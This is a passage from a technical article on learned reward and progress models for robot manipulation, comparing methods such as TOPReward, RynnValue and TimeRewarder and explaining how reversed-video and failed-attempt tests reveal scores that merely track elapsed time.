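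A score that just counts frames would have a VOC of 1, a serious weakness of the measure. GVL can't get a high VOC by counting frames because it receives them shuffled and has to recover their order from the images. It could still infer the order from the arm's position.

### TOPReward: the probability that the task is complete

GVL's results depend heavily on which vision-language model it uses. In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) ran GVL on 33 of the Open X-Embodiment datasets and measured an average VOC of 0.57 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and about zero with another open model, Molmo2-8B. They suspected that the open models understood the videos well enough but were bad at writing consistent numbers.

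TOPReward therefore avoids asking for a number. It gives the model the video up to frame t, states that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, and asks whether this is true. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. TOPReward reads off the probability of the token "True" and uses its logarithm as the score:

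r(t) = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction).

The score is 0 if the model assigns a probability of 1 to the task being complete, about −0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about −4.6 for 0.01. To draw a progress curve, Chen and colleagues repeat the question for longer and longer openings of the video, then rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the raw scores are −6, −4 and −1, the curve is 0, 0.4 and 1. Even a failed attempt reaches 1 after rescaling, so only the raw scores are suitable for comparing attempts.

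With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward averaged a VOC of 0.874 on the same 33 datasets. On the researchers' own benchmark, ManiRewardBench, it scored 0.942 across 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks, and 0.947 on a subset performed with two arms. A larger version of the model scored lower, at 0.864. Wrapping the question in the usual chat format reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's average VOC from 0.945 to 0.500 on three parts of the benchmark. Chen and colleagues think this may partly explain why TOPReward did worse than GVL with Gemini, whose interface requires the chat format.

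TOPReward isn't trained on time labels, but its input still reveals elapsed time, because the frames arrive in order and each question comes with a longer video than the last. If the model only became more confident as the video grew longer, the VOC would be 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VOC only measures order, and they tested separately whether the score depended on the instruction. Over 150 successful recordings, the average raw score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks. A score based only on the video's length would be the same in both cases.

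This is good evidence that the final score reflects the task. But the comparison uses complete videos, so it does not show whether the score would fall if the cup slipped halfway through.

Chen and colleagues also tried to tell 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.939 and the larger version 0.965. Their score combines how much the model's confidence grows over the video with a separate yes-or-no question about the whole video, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the progress curve.

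The robot experiment in TOPReward comes closer to testing the curve itself. It trained policies to copy demonstrations, giving more weight to actions after which the score rose steeply. If the score rose by the same amount at every step, like a time label, all the actions in a recording would have equal weight. The weighted policies scored higher than ordinary copying on all six tasks, for example 10 out of 10 against 7 for placing a doll in a box. This suggests that the size of the rise at each step contains useful information, but ten trials per task are too few to show how much.

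### RynnValue: blocking the cues that reveal time

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, trained a model on time labels from more than 7,000 hours of video, and took specific measures to stop it from reading the time. For each of eight frames from a clip, RynnValue predicts the number of seconds left until the task is complete:

v(t) = max(0, t_G − t),

where t_G is the estimated time of completion. The researchers set this time separately from the end of the file because many recordings continue after the robot has finished. The model also predicts the signed time between neighbouring frames in its input, which is negative if the second frame comes from earlier in the video.

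Seconds remaining are a temporal distance, so, like VIP's target, they depend on the demonstrator's overall speed. The fraction t/T doesn't depend on overall speed, but it is the same halfway through a ten-second task and a ten-minute task, even though the amount of work left is very different. In the researchers' comparison, predicting seconds ranked attempts somewhat better than predicting the fraction, but the fraction did better on some datasets.

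A model that receives several frames can find the time in at least four ways:

- **Frame position.** If the frames are in order, the eighth is always the latest.
- **Regular sampling.** If eight frames are ten seconds apart and the last shows completion, the answers are always 70, 60, 50 and so on down to 0. A model can learn this pattern without looking at the images.
- **Timestamps.** Some systems attach a time to each frame. RynnValue uses timestamps to compute its labels but does not include them in the input.
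- **Earlier predictions.** Once a model has estimated 70 and 60 seconds for two frames, it can extend the series to 50 without using the third image.

Huang and colleagues shuffle the training frames to remove the information in frame position. Half of the training sequences are in random order, and the rest mostly move forwards through the video but sometimes jump back. The researchers also choose the frames at random times so that the gaps between them vary.

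To keep the model from using its earlier predictions, RynnValue changes the model's attention, the mechanism through which each part of the input draws information from other parts. It computes each prediction at a group of special tokens placed after the frame. During training, these tokens can draw on the images and the instruction but not on the tokens for other frames' predictions. Later images can't draw on the prediction tokens either, because they could pass that information to later predictions.

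The researchers tested each measure by training the model without it. On a benchmark of robot attempts ranging from failures to clean successes, they ranked each task's attempts by the predicted time remaining at the last frame. Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 to 1, shows how closely this ranking matches the correct one. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so a τ of 0.704 means about 85% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.159 means about 58%.

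| Training | Average Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| All measures | 0.704 |
| Without isolated attention | 0.611 |
| Regular instead of random sampling | 0.207 |
| Without shuffling | 0.159 |

Shuffling and random sampling therefore matter far more than isolated attention. A likely reason is that a model that has learned to associate the final position with completion predicts almost no time remaining for every attempt, including failures, so it can't rank them. With both measures in place, training on time labels gave a higher average ranking score than the 0.655 achieved by Robometer, whose training includes comparisons between attempts.

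The ranking combines time predictions with a check that the video matches the instruction. RynnValue learns to make this check and to describe the video, and the test gives an attempt a very low score if the model finds a mismatch. Leaving out this language training reduced τ to 0.622.

After training, Huang and colleagues supply the frames in order and remove the isolation, so later predictions can use earlier ones. This raises the ranking score from 0.646 to 0.704 with the same trained model. They suggest that earlier predictions may provide useful context about the attempt, but caution that a ranking based on the last frame can't show whether the model has become better at detecting setbacks during the attempt.

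### Robot policies that count by the clock

*Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (Zhang and An, 2026) shows how strongly a network can come to depend on elapsed time. It examines robot policies that remember earlier camera images and use them to choose the next action. Although these are not reward models, both are trained on demonstrations performed at a steady pace, so time predicts progress.

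The researchers used two simulated tasks that require counting. In one, the robot places a cube on a target between one and five times and then presses a button. In the other, it carries a cube back and forth between two targets up to three times. They first predicted how many repetitions were complete from the time step alone, using the most common count at that time in other demonstrations. This rule was right 89% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second, about twice as often as always guessing the most common count overall. It was over 92% accurate on regular three-repetition demonstrations from two real-robot datasets. On recordings with a less even pace, it was less accurate but still much better than guessing.

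The researchers then tested whether a trained policy relied on this correlation. The policy's memory held 32 images spread evenly over the attempt, each with a timestamp. When they made the robot pause twice for five seconds, successes fell from 47 to 16 out of 50 attempts on the first task and from 44 to 10 on the second. In almost every failure, the robot pressed the button too early, as if it had done more repetitions than it had. When the researchers kept images from the pauses out of the policy's memory, success returned to nearly its original level.

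Changing only the timestamps had a similar effect. With timestamps that ran 1.5 times too fast, success on the first task fell to 18 out of 50, and every failure was an early press. With timestamps at half speed, the robot made extra repetitions.

Removing the timestamps did not solve the problem. A policy trained without them succeeded in only 21 and 14 of 50 attempts under pauses, because its memory sampled images by time and images from a pause still took up space in it. Adding pauses to the training data also failed to solve the problem, and it made the policy worse at counting when there were no pauses. Storing only one image in memory for any stretch in which the scene returned to an earlier state recovered at least half of the lost success, but this method relied on information from the simulator that a real robot would have to estimate.

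Zhang and An show that a network can use time as a cue when its data allow it to, and that blocking one cue may leave another available. Tests on reward models are needed to show how often they do the same.

### TimeRewarder: the signed distance between two frames

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, make the strongest experimental case for time labels. Their model has no clock to read. It receives two frames from a video, u and v, and predicts the signed temporal distance between them:

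d(u, v) = (v − u)/(T − 1).

In a 101-frame video, the distance from frame 20 to frame 45 is 0.25, and the distance from frame 45 to frame 20 is −0.25. Training includes pairs in both orders, and the model does not receive the frame numbers, so it has to infer the sign from the images alone.

During policy learning, the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next. The label for two neighbouring frames in order is always 1/(T − 1), the same constant difference as before. But the model must predict this label from the images, and the reversed pairs keep it from predicting the same positive value for every pair. If two frames look identical, their distances in the two orders cancel and the best prediction is 0, so a robot that stands still should get no reward. If the cup is in the gripper in one frame and on the table in the next, the pair resembles a reversed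 pair from a demonstration, and the prediction should be negative.

Two further choices help the model with small steps. The probability of choosing a pair Δ frames apart is proportional to 1/Δ, so close pairs are the most common. The model also predicts a probability for each of 20 bins covering the range from −1 to 1, instead of a single number. The training target splits its weight between the two nearest bins, which lets the model represent values in between.

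The fixed range also avoids a problem that Liu and colleagues found in VIP's loss. Multiplying all the ideal VIP distances for an N-step video by a constant c makes the loss 1 − cγ^N, which falls without limit as c grows. Training can still find useful distances, but minimising the loss doesn't guarantee them, and the researchers call the loss difficult to optimise reliably.

#### When time is the right label

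Liu and colleagues describe an ideal case in which time labels are correct. If a demonstrator always takes the fastest route to the goal, and actions have predictable results, then the label T − t is exactly the number of steps needed to reach the goal from frame t. Real demonstrators pause and fumble, so their labels are only approximate. The recordings in the main TimeRewarder experiments came from programs written to solve the tasks, and should be closer to the ideal than recordings of human operators.

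These programs provided 100 successful videos for each of ten tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems. The tasks included opening and closing windows, putting a ball in a basket, lifting a ring off a peg and pushing a kettle with a stick. TimeRewarder had higher VOC on new successful videos than VIP or GVL, but this result gives little information about how the methods score failed attempts.

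#### Failed attempts

The researchers then compared one successful and one failed attempt on each of two tasks. In the window task, the failed robot made the window-opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle, much like the empty-gripper motion in rollout C. VIP scored the motion as progress, as did Rank2Reward, a method that learns which of two frames comes later. TimeRewarder's score rose only when the robot moved the window. In the basketball task, the failed robot grasped the ball but never lifted it. TimeRewarder gave partial credit for the grasp, then scored the failed attempt lower than the successful one.

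The window example shows that a model trained only on successful videos and time labels can learn more than familiar motion. But the researchers chose the two failures as representative cases and did not report how often TimeRewarder scores such failures correctly.

#### Learning from the reward

The reinforcement learning results are much more extensive. For each task, Liu and colleagues trained policies for 200,000 practice steps with each of eight random seeds, using a reward that combined TimeRewarder's score with a bonus for success. On nine of the ten tasks, TimeRewarder learned fastest and had the highest final success rate, which was nearly perfect in most cases.

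It also beat Meta-World's own dense reward on nine of the ten tasks. Experts wrote that reward formula with access to the objects' exact positions, and researchers usually treat its results as an upper limit. Liu and colleagues suggest that the formula often gives too little guidance before the robot touches the object, whereas a demonstration video shows the whole approach.

The success bonus matters for interpreting the comparison because it marks when the task is really finished, so the learned score only has to guide the robot there. The researchers also ran the experiment without the bonus. They report only partial completion within 200,000 steps and mention no successes. It is unclear from their wording whether this result is for TimeRewarder or only for an additional baseline that tries to infer the demonstrator's actions.

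In tests of individual design choices, removing the reversed pairs sharply reduced performance on the basketball and stick-pushing tasks, where failed grasps are common, because the model rewarded the failures too highly. Predicting the plain time label, t/T, from a single frame also gave worse results than comparing two frames. Performance on tasks that need precise contact fell when all intervals were sampled equally.

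In another experiment, the researchers used only one robot video per task and added 20 videos of people doing the same task. On the three tasks they tried, the combination worked much better than either source alone.

#### Tasks that revisit the same scene

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TimeRewarder struggles with frequent back-and-forth motion. In their example, a robot reaches towards a drawer, opens it, places an object inside and withdraws its hand. The hand passes through the same position twice, once with four steps left and once with one step left. If the two images look the same, the model can only learn the average, 2.5, and its score may fall during a movement that advances the task.

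One proposed fix is to give the model a short history of frames instead of a single image. A few recent frames would show whether the hand is approaching or withdrawing. A counting task needs a longer history, because the second and third repetitions can look alike throughout. A history that covers the whole attempt would also let the model infer how much time has passed.

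## Testing the score by playing videos backwards

Playing a successful video backwards separates task progress from elapsed time, as with rollout A of the cup task. Researchers can run this test on existing recordings, without collecting failed attempts or labelling frames by hand.

### Why a clock gets a perfect VOC

GVL and TOPReward reported their results in value-order correlation (VOC), which uses forward playback only. Liu and colleagues, whose RoboValue benchmark adds the backwards test, compute VOC from N frames of a successful video of length T. If v(i) is the model's score at time t(i), then

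VOC = ρ(v(i), t(i)/T),

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. To calculate it, rank the scores from lowest to highest and let d(i) be the difference between the rank of score i and its place in the video. If no two scores are equal,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd(i)² / (N(N² − 1)).

The time-only baseline outputs t(i)/T, so its ranks match the frame order. Every d(i) is therefore 0 and its VOC is 1 on any video of any task. A constant score has no ranking, so RoboValue sets its VOC to 0 by convention.

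A correct score can even get a lower VOC than the clock. In rollout B, where the cup slips at frame 40 and the robot picks it up again, suppose the state-based scores at frames 20, 39, 45, 70 and 100 are 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 1. Their ranks are 2, 3, 1, 4 and 5. The squared differences between these and the time ranks 1 to 5 add up to 6, so VOC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7, while the clock still gets 1. RoboValue avoids this problem by computing VOC only on demonstrations without errors, but the clock and the correct score agree on those.

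### Cycle-VOC

Cycle-VOC adds the reversed video to the same calculation:

1. Take a successful clip with frames 1 to N.
2. Add the frames in reverse order, from N − 1 back to 1. Frame N is the turning point and appears once.
3. Score each point in this longer video. A model that uses earlier frames receives the forward half as well as the reversed frames played so far.
4. Over the first N frames, compute the rank correlation between the scores and the original frame numbers.
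5. Do the same over the last N frames, starting from the turning point. The original frame numbers now count down, so the scores should fall.
6. Average the two correlations.

The time-only baseline gets 1 on the forward half. On the reverse half, its score keeps rising while the frame numbers fall, which gives −1. Its Cycle-VOC is therefore (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

The table shows what several idealised scorers would get on a clean recording of the cup task. The "keeps its peak" scorer follows the cup until the task is complete and then never lowers its score.

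| Scorer | Forward half | Reverse half | VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-only | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its peak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Motion-only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| State-based | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cycle-VOC can be 0 for two very different reasons here, so interpreting it also requires VOC. If it is near half of VOC, a natural interpretation is that the model raises its score when the task is completed but does not lower it when the task is undone.

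### The RoboValue benchmark

RoboValue covers 35 tasks for two-armed robots, 15 in simulation and 20 on real machines. They include hanging mugs on a rack, folding clothes, arranging a tea set and packing a box. Operators wearing virtual-reality equipment controlled the robots and recorded 2,792 test trajectories, including clean successes, failures and recoveries. The standard setting, called in-domain, uses one robot platform in simulation and another in the real world. Two other settings change either the robot or the surroundings. For each measure, the researchers average the simulated and real tasks separately, then average the two results.

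Liu and colleagues checked the measures themselves with four reference scorers. The first outputs random numbers, the second always outputs 0.5, and the third outputs a score that rises linearly with playback position, including during the reversal. The fourth follows human annotations of the subtasks. All results are multiplied by 100.

| Reference | VOC | Cycle-VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.21 | −0.38 |
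| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | 100 | 0 |
| Annotations | 100 | 100 |

The linear reference is the time-only baseline, and it behaves as the arithmetic predicts.

### High VOC, poor reversal

The next table gives in-domain results for models that were not trained on the benchmark's tasks or given a reference demonstration of them. RoboReward grades a video clip on a five-level scale of task completion. Flora, from Nvidia, was trained to grade partial outcomes, and GPT-6.1 Sol is a general-purpose OpenAI model. The last column is calculated here as 2 × Cycle-VOC − VOC rather than taken from a published result, and it assumes that the forward half of the cycle scores the same as the ordinary VOC test.

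| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Reverse half (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward-32B | 93.59 | 25.32 | −43 |
| TOPReward-8B | 81.54 | 38.76 | −4 |
| RoboReward-8B | 83.40 | 43.00 | 3 |
| Flora | 94.17 | 83.36 | 73 |
| Robometer-4B | 86.05 | 89.43 | 93 |
| RynnValue-4B | 73.19 | 81.74 | 90 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.51 | 96.23 | 94 |

The assumption appears sound. RoboValue's leaderboard score combines VOC, the reverse-half correlation and a memory measure using published weights, so one can solve for the reverse-half correlation averaged over the three settings. For TOPReward-32B this gives about −22.8, the same value as the subtraction gives on the three-setting averages.

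#### TOPReward

An estimate of −43 means that TOPReward-32B's score tends to rise as the task is undone, though less consistently than a clock, which would get −100. TOPReward-32B has a higher VOC than both its smaller version and Robometer, but it ranks last of the three on Cycle-VOC. Chen and colleagues also found a higher VOC for TOPReward-32B than for Robometer on the Open X-Embodiment recordings (0.890 versus 0.838).

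The average combines very different results across tasks. In simulation, TOPReward-32B's Cycle-VOC was 89.04 for placing pieces on the pegs of a stacking toy and 85.39 for throwing bottles into a dustbin, but −0.22 for organising a table and −8.38 for storing a laptop and headphones. By the same subtraction, the reverse half scored about 79 on the stacking toy and −94 on the laptop task. TOPReward-32B therefore follows the reversal well on some tasks, but on others its output mostly keeps rising with elapsed time.

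With a different robot, the model's Cycle-VOC rose from 25.32 to 54.42, but its VOC barely moved, from 93.59 to 93.82, so VOC did not reflect the change in the model's response to reversal.

TOPReward asks the model whether the video shows the robot completing the task, and this wording may explain part of the problem. During the reverse half, the video still includes the forward half, in which the robot completes the task. "True" is therefore a defensible answer even after the cup has returned to the table, and a model that interprets the question this way would keep the score flat.

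A rising score is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues removed the written timestamps from TOPReward's input, so the model could not read the time directly. But they sampled the video about twice a second, so the input still grew longer as the video played. If the model's confidence grows with input length, that would produce the observed pattern, although the experiment does not isolate this cause.

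Rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. If the score climbs from −6 to −0.10 during the task and then rises gradually to −0.09 during the reversal, the reverse half gets −1, the same as for a large rise. A score that falls only from 1 to 0.99 during the reversal can get a perfect 1. A policy trained on those scores would gain or lose very little reward from the reversal, so the score curves matter as well as the correlation.

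#### RoboReward

RoboReward's Cycle-VOC is close to half its VOC, as it is for the scorer that keeps its peak. On the simulated task of arranging number tiles, it is almost exactly half. The 8B model had a VOC of 65.52 and a Cycle-VOC of 32.76, and the 4B model had 65.73 and 32.87. A grade that did not change during the reversal would produce these numbers. RoboReward's training suits it to judging whole clips, so it may keep giving a high grade to a clip that includes a completed task, whatever happens afterwards.

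Evidence from ordinary footage supports the same conclusion. Liang and colleagues tested reward models on real executions in which the robot achieved a condition and later lost it. RoboReward was good at filtering completed executions but worst at detecting regressions.

#### Models that follow the reversal

Robometer and RynnValue do slightly or considerably better on the reverse half than on the forward half. This may be because their input includes the finished scene by the turning point, so they can compare later frames with it. RynnValue's Cycle-VOC of 81.74 is also evidence that shuffling and random sampling removed much of its dependence on playback time.

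Both models receive eight frames spread evenly over the video so far. The number of frames hardly changes as the video plays, so it gives the models little information about elapsed time. But a model whose input grows with the video doesn't necessarily track elapsed time either. GPT-6.1 Sol receives the ordered frames up to the current moment and still scores 96.23.

The prompt probably helps the model score well on Cycle-VOC, because it describes the behaviour that the metric rewards. For each estimate, Liu and colleagues sent a separate request asking the model to infer the task's stages, keep credit for completed work and lower the estimate if that work came undone. Scores still differed between models given the same prompt, with Gemini 4 Argon at 88.52 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 81.35.

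### What reversal cannot reveal

LIV, which compares one image with a written instruction, scored 8.33 on both VOC and Cycle-VOC. Any single-frame scorer must get the same result on both, because it gives a frame the same score whether the video plays forwards or backwards. The forward and backward halves therefore contain the same pairs of scores and frame numbers in a different order, and their order does not affect the correlation.

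RoboValue's results for individual tasks confirm this. LIV scored 76.13 in both tests on hanging mugs and −33.16 in both on arranging number tiles. Its low average shows that it orders the frames poorly, not that it depends on elapsed time. For a model that scores each frame on its own, Cycle-VOC adds no information beyond VOC.

The motion-only scorer in the cup example also gets 1 on both measures, because the arm's routine runs backwards too.

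A model can also score well while nearly ignoring the instruction. Robo-Dopamine estimates the progress between two states and receives a recording of the task as a reference. The 8B preview of its second version scored 93.05 on VOC and 93.74 on Cycle-VOC. Liu and colleagues then paired each successful video with instructions from other tasks. The correct instruction gave a larger gain in predicted progress than every replacement in only 0.73% of videos, compared with about 10% for random scores. The reference recording may have made the instruction redundant, but a user who changed the instruction and kept the recording would get a misleading score.

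### Memory-VOC and the opposite weakness

In some tasks, the same scene recurs even when nothing goes wrong. In one RoboValue task, the robot presses a button five times and moves its arm back to a waiting position after each press. After the fourth press, the camera image at that position looks almost the same as it did after the second, although the robot has completed more of the task. The model has to use earlier frames to tell the two moments apart.

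Memory-VOC applies the VOC formula to successful recordings of eight such tasks, two in simulation and six on real robots. The tasks include striking a drum, entering a number on a keypad and swapping two blocks by way of an empty mat.

Robometer, which handled reversal well, scored 2.36 on Memory-VOC. RynnValue-4B scored −23.89, so its estimates tended to fall as these tasks advanced. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to earlier frames is not enough if the model does not retain what the robot accomplished in them. TOPReward-32B scored 90.72 and RoboReward-8B 81.77, but the linear reference scored 100, so a high score may come from tracking either the number of presses or the elapsed time.

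The drawer task shows how the two tests conflict. The robot opens the bottom, middle and top drawers, then closes the top, middle and bottom ones. The second half looks much like the first half in reverse, and the cabinet ends as it began, with every drawer closed. A correct score must still rise throughout, because the instruction covers both the opening and the closing. If the instruction were only to open the drawers, the second half would undo the task and the score should fall.

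A model that lowers its score whenever the scene returns to an earlier state will therefore do well on Cycle-VOC and badly here. This could explain Robometer's results, since its training includes rewound video, but RoboValue does not test this directly. A model that only tracks elapsed time will do badly on Cycle-VOC and well here.

Flora scored well on both Cycle-VOC (83.36) and Memory-VOC (90.52), as did GPT-6.1 Sol (96.23 and 89.82). A model that only tracked elapsed time could not do well on both, and neither could one that scored each frame on its own. But a model that counts familiar movements could, for example by raising its score each time the arm moves down, whether or not the finger reaches the button.

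### Reversed videos that could not happen

The reversed cup video looks plausible because a robot could ordinarily take a cup off a shelf and put it on a table. Other reversed videos show physically impossible motion. RoboValue's simulated tasks include throwing bottles into a dustbin and sweeping blocks into a dustpan. In reverse, the bottles rise out of the bin into the gripper, and the blocks slide towards the broom that had pushed them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed clip "need not represent a physically executable trajectory" and treat it as a controlled visual test.

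Reversed footage can look unnatural, which can distort the result in either direction. A model might lower its score because the footage looks strange, yet fail to lower it when a real robot knocks a bottle over. Another might respond correctly to real setbacks but misjudge reversed videos in which bottles fly upwards. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a model recognises lost progress.

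Even a plausible reversal differs from most setbacks, because progress disappears gradually and in reverse order as the arm retraces its path. When a robot drops a cup, most of the progress disappears within a second, and the arm may carry on towards the shelf. A model trained on rewound clips, such as Robometer, may recognise gradual reversals but miss sudden losses like this one. A high Cycle-VOC is therefore weaker evidence of general ability for Robometer than for a model that has never seen such clips.

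Recordings of real executions avoid the physically impossible motion that reversed videos can contain. Liang and colleagues test cases where a condition that had been met is then lost. The model must score the state before the loss higher than the state after it, so the test needs no exact target value. However, such recordings are rarer and need human labels, while anyone with a successful clip can reverse it. This makes reversal a useful early check. If a model's score keeps rising while a cup travels back to the table, the model needs further investigation before a robot learns from it.

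### A procedure for testing a new model

1. **Choose the clips.** Use clean successes that the model has not seen in training, from several tasks, and cut off any idle time at the end. Start with tasks that a robot could physically undo, such as placing, stacking, hanging and opening. Report tasks such as pouring, throwing and sweeping separately. Keep tasks that revisit the same scene for the Memory-VOC test.

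2. **Build one continuous video.** Play each clip forwards and then backwards, and keep the forward half in the model's input. Some earlier tests scored forward and reversed clips separately. A reversed clip on its own begins with the finished scene, which can mislead a model that treats the first frame as zero progress. Remove timestamps if the model will not have them in use.

3. **Add baselines.** Run a score that rises with playback time, a constant score and a random score through the same code. If the robot's joint positions are available, add a motion-only baseline that measures how far the arm has moved along its usual path. RoboValue's four references do not include one, and it shows how much of the result arm movement alone could explain.

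4. **Report each half and each task.** An average of 0 can come from 1 and −1 or from two halves with no correlation. Also measure the size of the fall, for example as the drop after the turning point divided by the rise before it. A score that returns to its starting value gets 1, and one that stays at its peak gets 0. The exact frame rate matters less: when Liu and colleagues halved and doubled it for four models, no Cycle-VOC changed by more than 0.42 points and the ranking stayed the same.

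5. **Read the measures together.** The table gives the most likely reading of each pattern.

| VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0 | High | The score follows playback time |
| High | About half of VOC | High | The score keeps credit after the task comes undone |
| High | High | Low | The score follows the current scene or arm position and loses track of earlier work |
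| High | High | High | The score uses history and responds to reversal, but may still count movements instead of their effects |
| Low | Low | Any | The model cannot order clean successes, so reversal says little about its use of time |

If the model falls between two rows, as TOPReward-32B does, the next step is to check the curves for individual tasks. You can test a task with a low Cycle-VOC by holding the last frame of the successful clip for as long as the reversal would have lasted. Nothing in the scene changes, so a score that keeps rising is responding to the extra playback time. If the score stays level during both the hold and the reversal, it still counts work that the reversed video has undone.

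## Testing the score on failed attempts

A score that tracks familiar motion instead of task success can pass the reversal test, so detecting it requires recordings in which the robot makes the usual movements but fails the task.

### Which failures to collect

Different failures expose different faults in a score, so a test set needs several kinds of failure. The table gives an example of each for the cup task.

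| Failure | In the cup task | Correct score | A wrong score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, then the usual motion | The robot drops the cup and opens an empty gripper over the shelf (rollout C) | Falls at the drop and stays low | It follows time or familiar motion |
| Stall | The robot hovers at the shelf and never lets go (rollout D) | Stays level, below 1 | It follows time |
| Near miss | The robot lets go too early and the cup lands just in front of the shelf | Ends below a success | It misses small differences in the end state |
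| Failed recovery | The robot reaches for the dropped cup and knocks it away | Stays low after the attempt | It gives credit for trying |
| Wrong object | The robot shelves a bowl | Stays low throughout | It ignores the instruction |

Rollouts C and D show why the test set needs more than one kind of failed attempt. The time-only scorer gives both full marks. The motion-only scorer also gives C full marks, but it scores D, a stall, below a clean success, as the state-based scorer does. The motion-only scorer would therefore pass a test that included only stalls.

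Changing the object named in a successful video's instruction is an easy substitute for recording attempts on the wrong object. Liu and colleagues did this in RoboValue and checked whether the original instruction gave a larger gain in score than the changed one. It did in 80.82% of cases for Flora, 78.74% for RynnValue-4B and 54.31% for Robometer. The figure was 8.70% for the 8B preview of Robo-Dopamine 2.0, mostly because the two instructions gave exactly the same gain.

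### Comparing scores with human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested three models on rollouts from RoboArena, a benchmark that runs robot policies at several sites. An evaluator chooses a task, runs several anonymous policies on the same robot from similar starting positions, and gives each rollout a score from 0 to 100. The study used 723 tasks with two to six rollouts each. Of these, 427 were pick-and-place tasks and only 47 involved using a tool, such as wiping a whiteboard.

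The models were ReWiND, GVL with OpenAI's GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine. ReWiND learns from time labels on demonstrations and from altered copies of those demonstrations. GVL's prompt asked for low scores when the robot did something undesirable or unsafe. Robo-Dopamine received three camera views and a goal image from a successful rollout, and the researchers then excluded that rollout from the test.

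For each rollout, the researchers added up the model's per-frame scores. They then took every pair of rollouts of the same task with different human scores, and calculated the fraction of pairs in which the rollout that people preferred also had the higher sum. Random guessing would give 0.5.

Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 on pick-and-place tasks, in the low to mid 0.6s on reorienting objects and pouring, and 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use. With only 47 tool-use tasks, agreement near 0.52 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

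In one video, a robot was told to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate and spilled some beside it. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising during the spill.

GVL received the frames in random order, so it cannot have produced its rising scores by counting them. More likely, the scores rose because the arm and the cup look much the same whether the nuts land on the plate or next to it. The lid case is different because the lid did get closer to the table. A score that measures only progress could reasonably rise there even while the robot violated the other half of the instruction. A user who cares about collisions needs a score that accounts for them.

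#### How the length of a rollout affects the ranking

Adding up per-frame scores makes the ranking depend on length. For a rollout of T frames, the time-only scores add up to

1/T + 2/T + … + 1 = (T + 1)/2,

so the longer rollout always wins.

Even an accurate score can rank a failed attempt above a successful one. Suppose a robot makes steady progress and has the cup on the shelf by frame 50, when the recording stops. Its state-based scores add up to 25.5. Suppose the score in rollout D, a failure, rises steadily to 0.8 by frame 60 and stays there until frame 100. Those scores add up to 56.4, so the failure ranks higher. Averaging over frames does not fix this, since the success averages 0.51 and the failure 0.56. If the recording of the success had continued to frame 100 with the cup in place, its total would have been 75.5.

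How much this matters for the study depends on when the recordings stopped and whether each rollout supplied the same number of scores. The sums understate how well the models agree with people if successes ended early and failures ran until a time limit, and overstate it if evaluators cut hopeless attempts short. Adding a time-only baseline to the comparison would show how much of the agreement could come from length alone.

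### Putting failures in the prompt

Tian and colleagues attribute the high scores to a lack of bad behaviour in the training data. To test this without retraining, they included examples of failure in GVL's prompt, at three levels of detail.

The lowest level was a short text list of common failures for each task, which a language model condensed from the evaluators' written comments. This list helped little or not at all. The next level added video frames of a real failure to each description, which raised agreement by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking, placing and pushing. Failures on these tasks tend to be obvious, such as a missed grasp.

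The highest level added a score for every frame of the failed example. RoboArena has no such scores, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference and used the scores of the less-preferred rollout as the example. This raised agreement by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one video the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included a scored failure.

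The result supports the researchers' explanation, but the test could have been stronger. The examples came from the same tasks that GVL scored, so a user with a new task and no recorded failures should expect a smaller gain. The comparison also didn't include a prompt with the same number of successful videos. Earlier work on GVL found that successful examples help too, so part of the gain could come from having examples of any kind.

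### Three objections

One objection is that cameras cannot record what matters, such as the contact a person feels and the clink they hear when handling a lid, so no amount of failure video will teach a model about them. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these rollouts accurately without touch or force readings. That is a fair point about force, but the evaluators may have had a better view than the models. Someone standing next to the robot can see around the gripper, whereas Liang and colleagues found that many views from a single camera do not show enough to judge the task. Asking people to rate the same frames the model received would show how much is missing from the images.

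A model's false-positive rate, the share of failures it mistakes for successes, seems impossible to estimate from successes alone. Having the model report its uncertainty, which some would prefer to collecting failed attempts, therefore would not remove the need for them. For example, the designers of SAFE, a monitor in the survey by Liang and colleagues, set its alarm threshold on successful rollouts, which limits false alarms but not the number of failures that pass unnoticed. Uncertainty estimates could still reduce the work of collecting failures by helping to identify the attempts most worth labelling.

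The last objection is that engineers should write checkable rules instead of learning a score. For instance, they could use signal temporal logic, a formal language, to state that the lid must eventually rest on the table and never touch the bowl. The researchers answer that such rules have been hard to extend to the open world, but they concede much of the objection by adding that rules and learned rewards may complement each other. For the lid, a rule would be more reliable than a general score if the robot could detect contact. Detecting contact from images would probably take another learned model, which would need examples of collisions.

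### Success, failure timing and recovery in RoboValue

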